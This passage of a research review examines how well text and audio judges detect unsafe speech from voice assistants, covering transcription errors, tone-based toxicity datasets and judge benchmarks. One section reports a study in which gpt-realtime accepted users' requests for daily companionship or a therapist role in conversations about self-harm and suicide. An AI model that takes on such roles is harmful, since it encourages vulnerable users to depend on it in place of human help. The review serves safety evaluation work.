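Zolkepli got better results by training on both silence and recordings in which someone actually says the stock phrases. His best version wrote words for 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. It still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without a voice, but he had collected those recordings because a recogniser had failed on them.

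### Accents, languages and synthetic voices

Some known weaknesses of recognisers matter mainly for human speech. Koenecke and colleagues found invented text in the transcripts of 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings of other speakers, and linked the difference to long pauses. An assistant's speech isn't affected by aphasia and needn't pass through a distant microphone in a noisy room. But these weaknesses can cause errors in the transcript of a user's request, which can mislead a judge that relies on it to interpret the reply.

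Language affects transcription errors on both sides of the conversation. Zolkepli ran large-v3 on 20 recordings of people in each of 58 languages and measured the character error rate. It was about 1% for Spanish, Italian and Dutch and 7.5% for the median language. For Amharic, Khmer and Somali it exceeded 140%, so the recogniser made more errors than there were characters to transcribe. A text judge can't give a useful verdict on such a transcript, and a clearer synthetic voice would probably not be enough to fix the errors.

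The text judge may also be weaker outside English. Kang and colleagues trained AudioGuard's text judge only on English examples, and its F1 score was 0.862 in English, 0.689 in Spanish and 0.562 in Hindi. They made the Spanish and Hindi test data by machine translation and speech synthesis, so translation and pronunciation errors could explain part of the gap.

Accent and dialect affect a synthetic reply only if the assistant speaks with them, as some now do on request. VoxSafeBench's higher rejection rates for African-American and Indian English came from synthetic clips, so synthetic speech can have this problem too. Errors with accented speech can fall on the words that matter most. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) tested spoken questions and found that corrupted names and badly garbled wording often occurred together in Nigerian speech.

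Synthetic speech can be hard to transcribe. Zolkepli had several synthesisers speak the same 48 phrases in 22 languages and transcribed the results. The median character error rate was zero for the best system, which his own company built, and 71% for the worst. The phrases were short, which makes recognition harder, and some errors may have come from synthesisers mispronouncing them. Developers should measure errors on their own assistant's voices, in every language it offers, instead of relying on a recogniser's published average.

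### How much accuracy a text judge loses

In an early experiment, *DeToxy* (Ghosh, Lepcha and colleagues, 2021) measured how transcription errors affect a classifier for harmful speech. The team assembled 20,271 recorded utterances, a quarter of which human annotators had labelled toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to drive someone out of a discussion. They trained a text classifier on reference transcripts, then tested it on both reference transcripts and a speech recogniser's output.

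The classifier's macro F1 score was 0.934 on reference transcripts. It fell to between 0.724 and 0.744 on transcripts from three versions of the recogniser, each trained on different speech. The score was slightly lower with the version that had the lowest word error rate, 26.9%, than with one that had a rate of 33%, which again suggests that the number of errors matters less than which words they affect. The score of a second text classifier, trained on written online comments, fell less, from 0.801 to about 0.68.

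Ghosh and colleagues also trained a classifier directly on audio, and it scored 0.877. It beat every combination of recogniser and text classifier, but not the text classifier with correct transcripts. Wrong words therefore seem to have done more damage than missing tone in this test. The choice of recordings partly explains this result, because the researchers used only collections in which a text classifier had already flagged at least 10% of the utterances.

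The recogniser in DeToxy made far more errors than a current one would on a clear synthetic voice. Whisper large-v3 has a word error rate of 3.5% on LibriSpeech, a standard set of recorded English reading, but in Zolkepli's tests the rate was 31.8% on everyday Malaysian speech and 34.5% on speech mixed with noise. A loss as large as DeToxy's is therefore plausible for difficult human recordings, but probably not for most assistant replies.

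The DeToxy classifiers were trained on clean text but tested on error-filled transcripts. Kang and colleagues reduced this mismatch when they trained AudioGuard's text judge. They converted text to synthetic speech, transcribed it and trained the judge on the imperfect transcripts, which exposed it to typical recognition errors and missing punctuation. Its accuracy rose from 0.902 to 0.936 on the main speech recordings and from 0.932 to 0.959 on a set made with a commercial voice generator. Average accuracy rose from 0.917 to 0.948, which cut the judge's errors by more than a third.

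The gain is worthwhile for such an easy change in training, but it comes from one experiment on synthetic speech, so it doesn't show that the judge would do better with human accents or noisy rooms. Such training also can't restore a lost word. If the transcript reads "Do take more than four of these tablets", a judge might learn to flag the odd phrasing as suspect, but it can't determine whether the recogniser dropped a "not" or the assistant left it out.

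### Generated text or a fresh transcription?

A developer can often choose between two transcripts. One is the text the assistant generated, which chained systems always produce and some newer models produce alongside their audio. The other is a transcription of the recording, which OpenAI used for GPT-4o.

The generated text contains no recognition errors and no sentences invented during silence. It may also be available early enough to stop a reply before the user hears it. But it records what the model was supposed to say, and the audio can skip a word, garble a dose or continue after the text has ended. When Zolkepli had one synthesiser copy a voice from a short sample, 67.9% of its outputs were more than twice as long as the original clip, and the median output was 3.27 times as long. A judge that read only the intended phrase would miss the extra speech.

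A fresh transcription is made from the audio the user would hear, so it can reveal added, missing or altered words. But it also introduces the recogniser's errors, and a recogniser that favours plausible sentences may correct a badly spoken one. Neither transcript reliably represents a scream or a sneer.

A developer can compare the generated text with a fresh transcription of the audio without human labels, by treating the text as the reference and calculating the transcription's word error rate. A mismatch means that the synthesiser departed from the text or the recogniser made a mistake, and someone can listen to the recording to find out which. Researchers already use similar comparisons to filter test and training clips. Zolkepli kept a synthetic clip only if a recogniser recovered the phrase and the recording was about the right length. In one batch, 77.8% of 15,675 clips passed.

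A single cut-off on the error rate would be too crude for a safety check, since the dropped "not" in the tablet example produced a mismatch of only 5%. It would be better to flag any extra sentence and any difference in a negation, number or drug name, however low the overall rate. The developer can also run the text judge on both transcripts and review every reply that gets two different verdicts.

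A second recogniser can help find the cause of a mismatch, because many errors are specific to one model. On clips where Whisper large-v3 got stuck repeating itself, its faster variant did the same only 17.2% of the time. Agreement between recognisers is weaker evidence that a transcript is correct, because Barański and colleagues found 13 phrases, including "thank you", that all seven of their systems invented.

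The comparison also depends on how well the recogniser handles the language. Zolkepli set a separate limit for each language, based on the recogniser's performance on real speech, and excluded nine languages where that performance was too poor. Almost every reply in those languages would show a mismatch, so a developer would need listeners who speak them.

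## Has tone been shown to change whether speech counts as harmful?

Text judges can't detect harm that lies only in tone, so it matters how often tone changes a verdict in practice. Most of the evidence comes from recordings of people, because researchers have collected and labelled hostile human speech for years. Much less evidence covers assistants' own voices. The most direct study, of OpenAI's gpt-realtime, found that the voice changed during difficult conversations but did not test whether the change harmed anyone.

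Speech datasets define "toxic" differently. Some count only insults, threats, hate and obscenity, while others also include sarcasm or a voice that is merely frightening.

### How much toxicity do labellers attribute to delivery?

In *MuTox*, Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) had professional annotators label short clips of speech in 30 languages, with 20,000 clips each in English and Spanish and 4,000 in each of the other languages. Annotators who called a clip toxic then said whether the toxicity came from particular words or from the effect on a listener. If they chose the effect on a listener, they specified an aggressively raised voice, an aggressive tone or a veiled threat.

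The guidelines' example of a veiled threat is "it would be a shame if something happened to your family". Most readers would recognise the threat from the words alone, so the second answer covers more than tone. Annotators found toxicity in 16% of the English clips and 19% of the Spanish ones, but Costa-jussà and colleagues discuss the results by type of language, such as profanity and hate speech, and do not report what share was due to delivery.

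The way they chose the clips would also have made such a share hard to interpret. They ran a text classifier over transcripts and picked clips across its categories of toxicity, along with some it scored as clean. A clip with polite words and a vicious tone could enter the English or Spanish collection only by chance, as one of those scored as clean. Costa-jussà and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the collection towards toxic wording.

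Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ToxicTone*, asked labellers about tone in more detail. Eleven native speakers of Mandarin spent about 900 hours labelling 52,062 clips, each between two and ten seconds long. Four people labelled each clip, and a fifth broke ties. Labellers could attribute toxicity to specific words or to an angry, dismissive, sarcastic or threatening tone, and could choose more than one source.

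The annotators judged 16,727 clips toxic, and nearly 8,000 clips have the label for specific words. If every toxic clip has at least one source of toxicity, more than half were judged toxic because of tone alone. This probably overstates the effect of tone, because the definitions of the tone labels refer partly to wording. For example, Luo and colleagues say that derogatory adjectives mark a dismissive tone and that a sarcastic tone often relies on double meanings. They also used a text classifier to select clips, which cut 770,000 segments to about 52,000.

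*Beyond Content* (Ba, Yi and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest count of speech that is toxic only in its delivery. The count comes from ToxiAlert-Bench, an English collection of 32,561 clips built for this purpose. Two audio-language models first screened real recordings for harm, and people checked the results. Two experts then independently labelled whether each clip was harmful, what kind of harm it contained, and whether the harm came from the words, the delivery or both. Their agreement was high (kappa = 0.82).

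Of the 16,232 toxic clips, 6,728 are toxic only in delivery, or 41%. But Ba and colleagues made most of these on purpose. They had GPT-4o write sentences with harmless wording and a commercial synthesiser perform them in character voices that were likely to sound sarcastic, frightening or sexual. This produced 6,408 toxic clips. If the experts kept the intended label for all of them, the collection divides as follows:

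| Source of toxicity | All toxic clips | Synthetic | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 6,953 | 0 | 6,953 (71%) |
| Delivery only | 6,728 | 6,408 | 320 (3%) |
| Both | 2,551 | 0 | 2,551 (26%) |
| Total | 16,232 | 6,408 | 9,824 |

The 41% reflects how many clips the team chose to synthesise. In real recordings, delivery alone accounts for about 3% of the toxicity, although it contributes to another 26%.

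Even the 3% is uncertain. The real recordings came from existing speech collections, including audiobooks, interviews and acted dialogue, in which people seldom menace one another. The models that screened them may also have missed hostile delivery. When Ba and colleagues later tested a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, its F1 score for recognising delivery as a source of harm was only 20%. (F1 combines the share of real cases a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.)

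The labelling scheme lowers the count further because it lets only sarcasm, horror and sexual content be labelled toxic for delivery alone. Ba and colleagues set this limit because they found no stable pattern of such toxicity in other categories. All 208 clips in the threats category have toxic wording, with or without a toxic delivery. A menacing "I'll be right here all night" would have to be labelled horror or safe. But the horror category also includes speech that may be unsettling without being harmful, such as a well-read ghost story.

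None of the three teams reports having one group judge the transcripts and another judge the recordings. That comparison would show how many verdicts change when people hear the speech. Asking annotators whether the toxicity is in the words or the voice is a weaker method, because hearing an angry voice may make the words seem harsher too.

Yang and colleagues came closer in 2024 to testing the same words in different tones. For their sarcasm clips, they had a synthesiser speak each sentence five times with "angry emotion, and a mocking tone" and five times in a happy, excited voice. Three annotators had agreed beforehand that each sentence was harmless on its own but became risky when paired with a written description of the hostile tone. Their labels therefore apply to the description, and the synthesiser may not have produced the tone it described.

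The other three categories in that experiment cover bias by age, gender and ethnicity, and they don't test tone. Each clip has two speakers, and the researchers changed only the first. In the age clips, for instance, a young person makes the same remark to an elderly person in one version and to another young person in the other. The remark becomes risky because of who it is addressed to. A judge of an assistant's replies could face the same problem, since it may need to know the user's age to recognise a patronising answer.

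### Does sound improve detection?

If tone adds information about toxicity, a detector that uses the recording should do better than one that uses only a transcript. The DeToxy experiment had mixed results, since its audio classifier did worse than a text classifier only when the text classifier was given correct transcripts.

The MuTox toxicity classifier did worse with recordings than with transcripts in English and Spanish. Costa-jussà and colleagues trained it to take either a recording or a transcript made by Whisper. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic clip higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing. On the English test clips, the classifier scored 0.63 from speech and 0.75 from transcripts. The Spanish figures were 0.65 and 0.73, but the averages over all the languages tested were almost equal, at 0.79 and 0.80.

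This doesn't show that tone is irrelevant to toxicity. The classifier works on the output of SONAR, an encoder that converts spoken and written sentences into a shared numerical representation, rather than on the raw sound. An encoder that gives a spoken sentence nearly the same representation as its written form has probably discarded much of the tone.

Luo and colleagues' results support this explanation. They tested SONAR alongside XLS-R, a speech encoder that retains more of the sound, and a third encoder trained to represent emotion:

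| Features given to the detector | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion only | 48.0% | 72.2% |
| SONAR, from the recording | 54.0% | 73.4% |
| SONAR, from the transcript | 57.5% | 72.8% |
| XLS-R, from the recording | 60.9% | 75.0% |
| Transcript and emotion | 62.5% | 73.8% |
| Transcript, XLS-R and emotion | 64.2% | 77.9% |

With SONAR, the transcript again gave a better F1 score than the recording. Adding XLS-R and emotion features to the transcript raised F1 by 6.7 points and accuracy by 5.1 points, or about 270 more correct verdicts on the 5,207 test clips. The emotion features did poorly on their own, so a detector that only flagged angry voices would not be enough.

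The gain is evidence for using sound, but some of it may not come from tone. XLS-R also represents the spoken words, and it could have recovered some that the transcript got wrong. The text-only detector was a small classifier on top of SONAR, so a large language model given the same transcripts might have closed part of the gap. Luo and colleagues' separate results for each source of toxicity help to distinguish these explanations. Every combination of features did about equally well at recognising toxicity in specific words, while the full combination was best for angry and sarcastic tones, as expected if the sound contributes tone. The exception was threatening tone, for which transcripts alone did best, but only about 560 clips had that label.

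Ba and colleagues report larger improvements, but their results are weaker evidence for the value of sound. Their detector, ToxiAlert, uses the recording to predict both the kind of toxicity and its source. It put 80.0% of test clips in the right category, compared with 70.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, its strongest competitor. But they did not compare it with a text judge given transcripts, and ToxiAlert had been trained on the same collection while Gemini had not. When Ba and colleagues trained the older DeToxy detector on their data and asked only whether a clip was toxic, ToxiAlert was barely more accurate, at 86.3% compared with 85.7% for DeToxy.

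Among clips that were toxic only in delivery, ToxiAlert correctly classified 91.6% of the sarcasm clips, 97.6% of the horror clips and 98.1% of the sexual clips. These figures are hard to interpret because most of the delivery-only clips in both the training and test data came from one synthesiser, and the team chose particular character voices for the toxic ones. The wording also differed. GPT-4o wrote sentences full of dread or innuendo for the toxic clips, while the safe synthetic clips came from neutral or benign prompts. A detector could therefore do well by recognising certain voices, or even the themes of the sentences, without learning what makes a delivery hostile.

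### Sound can clear a speaker as well as convict one

Hearing a remark can also make it seem less suspicious. Friends insult each other affectionately, and people quote slurs to object to them. Text classifiers often wrongly flag such remarks, as well as neutral mentions of groups that are common targets of abuse, such as women, Muslims or gay people.

*On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to the recording reduces these false alarms. The researchers relabelled 1,954 English and Spanish clips from the MuTox test data. Three of them labelled each language, judging the audio before seeing a transcript. They also recorded whether the speaker mentioned a gender, religion, ethnicity or other social group, and corrected the 21% of transcripts that were wrong.

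Bell and colleagues then compared four detectors. ETOX searches for words on a list, and Detoxify is a neural network that classifies text. The other two are versions of MuTox, both trained on speech and text. When classifying speech, one uses only the transcript and the other also uses the recording. Comparing these two versions gives the best estimate of what the recording adds.

With only a transcript, MuTox wrongly flagged harmless clips more often when they mentioned a group, such as women or Muslims, than when they didn't. With the recording as well, its false-alarm rate was low, and lower still for clips that mentioned a group. For example, this version wrongly flagged fewer clips about women and none about Muslims. However, both versions had higher false-alarm rates for clips that mentioned Black people, and higher rates again for clips that mentioned white people.

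Transcription errors don't explain the difference. Bell and colleagues reran the text detectors on the corrected transcripts, and the false-alarm rate on group mentions barely changed. A better speech recogniser would do little to prevent these false alarms, at least in English and Spanish.

The MuTox version with the recording may have had a low rate of false alarms partly because it seldom flags anything. It had the worst F1 score of the four detectors. A larger share of its alarms were correct than of the transcript-only version's, so its lower F1 must mean that it missed more toxic clips. A general tendency to flag less doesn't easily explain why mentioning a group had opposite effects on the two versions, but Bell and colleagues ran no significance tests and describe the work as exploratory.

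Detoxify, which never receives sound, also had a low false-alarm rate that fell when a group was mentioned. Neither Detoxify nor MuTox, when given the recording, flagged any of the 48 clips that the annotators could not settle. A detector can therefore avoid this bias without hearing the speaker. The narrower conclusion is that a detector trained on speech and text can become more biased if it later receives only text.

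The annotators' experience is better evidence that sound helps people. All three had at first agreed on only 66% of the clips. When they met to discuss difficult cases, many clips that had seemed ambiguous became clearer once they went back to the recording. Others remained unclear. In one, someone says "We are gonna have a talk, you and me" and adds an obscene insult, and the annotators couldn't tell whether the speaker was joking.

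The Mandarin collection may contain many more examples of speech that sounds less toxic than its transcript. Luo and colleagues' text classifier had given high toxicity scores to all but about 600 of the clips, yet listeners called 68% of the collection non-toxic. A friendly tone may have led listeners to judge some of these clips non-toxic, but classification and transcription errors would produce the same disagreement.

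### An assistant's voice in conversations about mental health

An assistant's voice can affect how a user understands its words, which matters most when the user is vulnerable. *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, examined whether an assistant's warmth might encourage someone to depend on it instead of other people.

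The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to draft 38 scripts for the user's side of a conversation. The scripts covered nine conditions from World Health Organization guidance, including depression, self-harm, dementia and bereavement. The researchers reviewed each script against a note on what a safe assistant should and should not do. For example, it should acknowledge suicidal thoughts and offer a crisis line, and it should not present itself as a substitute for human help.

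Each script has seven turns. In the first three, the user asks for information and gives some personal background. The user then describes trouble with sleep, appetite or work, admits to having told nobody else, and says this conversation feels different from talking to people. In the last turn, the user makes a single request. In 19 scripts the user asks for continuing company, for example by asking the assistant to "check in on me every day". In the other 19 the user asks the assistant to take on a role, such as therapist.

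Kim and colleagues ran every script on gpt-realtime twice, once with spoken replies and once with written ones, for a total of 532 replies. The user's side was the same synthetic speech both times. They then gave GPT-4o the text of the user's latest turn and of the reply, but no audio. GPT-4o rated the warmth of the wording and decided whether the assistant had promised a continuing relationship or accepted a personal or caring role. The researchers also used software to measure pitch, loudness and other properties of the recorded spoken replies.

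At the last turn, the reply accepted the request in 22 of the 38 scripts when spoken (58%) and 24 when written (63%). McNemar's test, which considers only the scripts where the two versions gave different answers, gave p = 0.73, so a gap at least this large would be common if speech and writing made no difference. That value is consistent with eight scripts differing, five accepted only in writing and three only in speech.

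Kim and colleagues report that the gap was concentrated in the scripts about self-harm and suicide, where the written version accepted more often. There were only eight of these scripts, too few to estimate precise rates, but they do indicate the direction of the difference. If the pattern is real, the spoken version's wording was safer in the most dangerous conversations.

GPT-4o found this pattern by reading transcripts, although the study's abstract presents it as something that an evaluation based only on transcripts would miss. A developer could miss such a difference by testing the model only in writing and assuming that the results also applied to speech, but would find it by transcribing the spoken replies and giving them to a text judge. Transcripts would also show the errors in a separate test, in which the researchers put 500 medical exam questions to gpt-realtime. Its accuracy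 was 3.4 percentage points lower in audio than in text, and 5.1 points lower when the user began by expressing fear.

The acoustic measurements are different, because a transcript can't contain most of them. The researchers compared each script's last reply with its first three:

| Property of the assistant's speech | Average change at the last turn | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4.47 seconds shorter | below 0.001 |
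| Speed | 0.40 words per second faster | below 0.001 |
| Average pitch | 4.74 Hz lower | below 0.001 |
| Variation in pitch | 1.40 Hz smaller | 0.119 |
| Loudness | 1.49 decibels quieter | below 0.001 |
| Jitter (small irregularities in pitch) | 0.005 lower | 0.222 |
| Combined "warmth" measure | 0.011 lower | below 0.001 |

Some of these changes are consistent but small. The fall in pitch is less than a semitone at ordinary speaking pitches. The increase in speed, about 24 words a minute, would be easier to notice.

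### Did the voice do any harm?

Kim and colleagues conclude that auditors of such a system should evaluate the words and the voice together. The advice is sensible, but their measurements don't establish that the voice made any reply less safe.

The first weakness is in comparing early turns with late ones, because the replies differ in content as well as voice. Someone who asks about symptoms needs a long, informative answer, while someone who asks for daily company can get a short one. Reassurance may also call for a different pace and pitch from a list of medical facts. The voice could therefore have changed simply because the content did. Length is also a poor example of hidden information, because a reader can see from the transcript that a reply is short.

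Kim and colleagues also made the synthetic user sound sadder as the disclosures became more serious, so the assistant may have adjusted to the user's voice and not to the final request. The position of the reply could matter too, since the request always came last and some speech generators drift during long conversations. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) reports that an open voice model's speech matched its target speaker less closely over longer contexts, with a similarity score falling from 0.757 to 0.685. That drift affected voices the model was copying from a sample, and gpt-realtime used a preset voice, so the same problem may not have occurred here.

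It is also unclear whether the assistant became less warm. The combined measure treats loud speech with varied pitch as warm, but people often lower their voices to sound tender or intimate. Kim and colleagues accept that warmth could lie in features they didn't measure, such as breathiness. The two colleagues who listened to a sample of conversations heard warmth mainly in particular phrases and later turns.

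Even if the voice did become colder, the effect on safety could go either way. A cold delivery might discourage a lonely user from treating the assistant as a friend, or it might sound like rejection to someone who has just mentioned suicide. The study had no real users and measured neither outcome. It shows that a transcript misses a change in the voice, but all the unsafe acceptances it counted were in the words.

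A stronger experiment could use most of the same materials. Some scripts could end with an ordinary request, which would show whether the assistant's voice changes simply because a conversation is long. Keeping the user's voice constant would test whether the assistant was copying the user's sadness. The researchers could test whether delivery matters for safety by recording one reply that agrees to check in every day in several tones, then asking clinicians and people with relevant experience to judge each version. They plan to involve both groups in future work.

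### Other measurements of assistants' delivery

Several other projects from 2026 measure how assistants speak, mostly to make them more pleasant or responsive. *Sympatheia* (2026) describes a voice assistant that receives a target emotion for each reply. Seven acoustic features of the replies, including pitch, loudness and speaking rate, varied with the target, so the instruction affected delivery as well as word choice. A safety team could use the same method to check that a crisis-line referral stayed within an approved range of speed and loudness, but the team would still need evidence that replies outside the range were harmful.

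*EmoS* (2026) includes a test in which the user's mood changes partway through a conversation, and the change is clearer from their voice than from their words. A good assistant should notice and adapt both its answer and its delivery. An assistant that stays solemn after hearing good news would do badly on this test, but under most safety policies its reply would not count as unsafe.

The NemotronLabs developers measured safety separately from the voice. They gave the model 520 harmful instructions in synthetic speech, and the benchmark's standard evaluator detected a refusal in every reply. The drop in speaker similarity comes from a different test, of the speech generator alone. Neither test shows whether the refusals kept the right voice or sounded suitable.

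Automatic judges could in principle supply the missing verdicts, but when *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) varied only the tone, different judges' scores moved in different directions.

### From abusive people to speaking assistants

The work on human speech supports fairly well the conclusion that an assistant's synthetic voice can make harmless wording sound hostile or sexual enough for people to label it toxic. The thousands of clips in ToxiAlert-Bench show this more directly than recordings of real arguments do, because they are also synthetic. But Ba and colleagues chose character voices to produce that effect, so the clips show that a speech generator can do it when asked. They don't show how often an assistant would do it unprompted.

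The rates from recordings of people don't carry over to voice assistants. People shout at each other in games and live streams, while developers train assistants to be polite and usually give them a few preset voices. Even in human speech, the estimated share of toxicity due to delivery alone ranges from about 3% in Ba and colleagues' real recordings to perhaps half in the Mandarin clips, depending on the source of the recordings and the definition of tone.

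Detectors trained on abusive human speech may also be unreliable on assistants, since some perform badly even on a different collection of human speech. On the Mandarin clips, the MuTox detector found only 22% of the toxic speech. Luo and colleagues' detector, trained on clips from the same collection, found 63%.

Assistants should be easier to judge in one respect. Bell and colleagues often couldn't interpret a clip because it lasted only a few seconds and began or ended mid-thought. A developer testing an assistant has the whole conversation, including the user's request and the product's instructions, and doesn't have to guess whether, for example, the speaker is reading a Bible passage aloud.

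The larger difficulty is that the harms differ. Annotators of human speech look for aggression, contempt and sexual content, whereas the danger in Kim and colleagues' scripts comes from an assistant that seems too caring and promises a relationship it can't provide. A gentle voice may make that promise more persuasive. But none of the three human collections has a label for excessive warmth, so a detector trained on them would probably rate the gentlest version as the safest.

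## Do judges that hear the audio catch more unsafe speech than judges that read it?

An audio judge could in principle match a text judge on wording and beat it on tone, because a recording contains both the words and how they are spoken. In practice it may do worse, because it has to recognise the words before it can assess them, and a model that understands sound well may be poor at applying a safety policy.

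The clearest way to compare the two is to give judges the same conversations as audio, as text and as both. Amir Ivry and Shinji Watanabe did this on a large scale in *LALM-as-a-Judge* (ICML 2026). Judges did best with text when the transcript was perfect, but the way Ivry and Watanabe made the conversations gave text an advantage.

### One unsafe turn per conversation

Ivry and Watanabe started with 100 harmless English conversations of three to ten turns each, written by language models and voiced by a synthesiser. GPT-4o then rewrote one turn at a time to add a harm from one of eight categories: hate, harassment, violence, sexual content, self-harm, deception, dangerous activities, and a general category for anything unsafe. Each harm had one of five severities, from a barely noticeable hint of unease to explicit violence or dangerous statements. Rewriting each of the about 600 turns for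 every category and severity produced 24,000 unsafe versions.

GPT-4o also chose an emotion for each new line, and a synthesiser spoke the line using the original turn as a sample of the speaker's voice. The rest of the conversation stayed the same. Human raters had both the recording and the transcript for a sample of the unsafe versions, and they recognised nearly all of them as unsafe.

The original audio judges were three open audio-language models, Qwen2-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and MERaLiON-2. Each judged the conversations from the audio alone, from the transcript alone and from both together. Llama 3.1, a text-only language model of similar size, judged the transcripts. Every judge scored each conversation from 0 (completely unsafe) to 1 (completely safe). The instructions listed what to look for in the relevant category of harm, so the judges had an easier task than a product filter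 that isn't given the category in advance.

### What the two measures mean

Ivry and Watanabe compared the average score for the safe conversations with the average at each severity:

drop at a severity = average score of safe conversations − average score at that severity

sensitivity = the smallest of the five drops

specificity = pairs of severities in the right order ÷ 10

Suppose a judge gives the safe conversations an average of 0.90 and the unsafe ones these averages:

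| Severity | Average score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very mild) | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 5 (severe) | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The judge's sensitivity is 0.10, its smallest drop. The five severities form ten pairs, and the judge orders nine of them correctly, so its specificity is 0.9. It misorders only severities 2 and 3, where the milder conversations get the larger drop.

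Ivry and Watanabe use "sensitivity" and "specificity" in an unusual way. In medical testing, for example, sensitivity is the share of sick people a test identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Neither of their measures counts false alarms or shows how many unsafe conversations a judge would catch.

The average drop in a judge's scores doesn't determine its catch rate. A judge that gave every safe conversation 0.90 and every unsafe one 0.80 would have a sensitivity of 0.10, but a cut-off of 0.85 would separate them perfectly. Another judge could have a sensitivity of 0.30 but scores so scattered that many unsafe conversations scored higher than safe ones. The measures work best for comparing the same judge with different inputs, though the spread of its scores could still change between them.

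### With a perfect transcript, the text judge did best

The table gives the best results from the full evaluation of the original four judges, using reference transcripts wherever a judge received text:

| Judge | Best sensitivity | Input that gave it | Best specificity | Input that gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.457 | Transcript | 0.941 | Transcript |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.280 | Transcript and audio | 0.824 | Transcript |
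| Qwen2-Audio | 0.231 | Transcript and audio | 0.800 | Transcript and audio |
| MERaLiON-2 | 0.229 | Audio | 0.937 | Transcript |

Llama's lead in sensitivity is large, but the difference between text and audio may not explain all of it. Llama is a different model from the other three and may be better at applying written safety rules. The comparisons within each audio judge keep the model the same and change only the input.

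Adding audio to the transcript barely changed the sensitivity of two of those judges. Qwen2-Audio went from 0.229 to 0.231, and Flamingo stayed at about 0.28. Audio alone was much worse for Flamingo, at 0.154, but it was the best input for MERaLiON. A developer who tests only one of these models could therefore conclude that audio helps or that it hurts, depending on the model.

Audio helped more with ordering severities. Qwen2-Audio's specificity rose from 0.667 with the transcript to 0.800 with both inputs. Across the audio judges, adding audio to the transcript improved the ordering in seven of the eight categories, and audio alone improved it in six. With both inputs, specificity rose from about 0.54 to 0.71 for hate and from about 0.61 to 0.76 for deception. When Ivry and Watanabe pooled all the categories, however, Flamingo and MERaLiON still ordered severities best from the transcript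 alone.

Llama was the most sensitive judge but also the least consistent. Its sensitivity differed by 0.31 on average depending on whether the unsafe turn came first or last. For Qwen2-Audio, the difference was 0.029 with transcripts alone and 0.294 when the model also received the audio. Ivry and Watanabe recommend scoring one turn at a time where consistency matters. That would suit most checks on voice assistants, since the developer usually wants a verdict on a particular reply.

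The wording of the instructions also affected sensitivity, changing it by as much as 0.4, more than twice the gap between Llama and the best audio judge. Ivry and Watanabe tried five sets of instructions and picked the best one for each judge and input using cross-validation, which tests a choice on conversations not used to make it.

The speech synthesis slightly disadvantaged the audio judges. When Ivry and Watanabe resynthesised a harmless turn without changing its words, the audio judges' safety scores rose by 0.014 to 0.031. Every unsafe version contains a newly synthesised turn, so this effect would make the unsafe versions seem slightly safer to these judges. It is far too small to explain Llama's lead of 0.177 over Flamingo.

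### A second table with different numbers

Ivry and Watanabe later added three audio-language models: Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their table of all six audio judges gives very different values for the original three. Flamingo's best sensitivity, for instance, is 0.048 in this table and 0.280 in the full evaluation. Values from the two analyses shouldn't be combined, so a gap between Llama in the first and Gemini in the second would mean nothing. The sensitivities in the six-judge table, again with reference transcripts, are:

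| Judge | Transcript | Audio | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | −0.015 | 0.011 | −0.114 |
| MERaLiON-2 | 0.204 | 0.169 | 0.198 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.037 | −0.064 | 0.048 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.028 | 0.089 | 0.090 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | −0.126 | −0.158 | −0.109 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.066 |

A negative value means that, for at least one severity, the judge rated the unsafe conversations safer on average than the safe ones. MiniCPM did this with every input.

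In this table, adding audio to the transcript didn't clearly make any of the six judges more sensitive. Qwen2-Audio got worse, and for the other five judges, the 95% confidence intervals with and without audio overlap. This overlap doesn't prove that audio made no difference, especially as each judge scored the same conversations with every input.

Qwen2.5-Omni comes closest to one, at 0.090 with both inputs compared with 0.028 from the transcript. But its specificity fell from 0.3 to 0, so with both inputs it put every pair of severities in the wrong order. Gemini had a perfect specificity of 1 with every input, despite its small drops. It may separate mild from severe harm reliably while using only a narrow part of the scale, which is another reason not to rank judges by sensitivity alone.

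### What happened when Whisper wrote the transcripts

A developer seldom has a reference transcript of a recording, so Ivry and Watanabe repeated the test with transcripts from two sizes of Whisper. The results for Llama in the full evaluation were:

| Transcript | Word error rate on unsafe turns | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0% | 0.457 | 0.941 |
| Whisper-Large | 1.95% | 0.282 | 0.924 |
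| Whisper-Base | 5.27% | 0.288 | 0.918 |

Sensitivity fell by 38% with Whisper-Large, while the severity ordering hardly changed. Llama's lead over the audio judges also disappeared, since Flamingo had a sensitivity of 0.294 when it read the Whisper-Base transcripts. The advantage of text in this experiment therefore depended on having the exact words.

Ivry and Watanabe's reference transcripts are the lines they gave the synthesiser, so a developer who can give the judge the text the assistant generated may avoid most of the loss.

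Ivry and Watanabe attribute the fall to trigger words. They argue that only a few words make a conversation unsafe, so a few errors can remove the evidence the judge needs. This could explain some missed harms, but it doesn't fit the numbers well.

If each unsafe turn depends on one decisive word and Whisper is equally likely to get any word wrong, Whisper-Large would mistranscribe that word in about 2% of turns. Even if Llama rated all of those turns as completely harmless, its sensitivity would fall only from 0.457 to about 0.448.

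The errors could explain a 38% fall in sensitivity only if they were extremely concentrated on the decisive words. If turns average 20 words, an error rate of 1.95% gives 39 errors per 100 turns, and almost every one would have to remove all the harm from a different turn. Longer turns would contain more errors, which would make this explanation somewhat more plausible.

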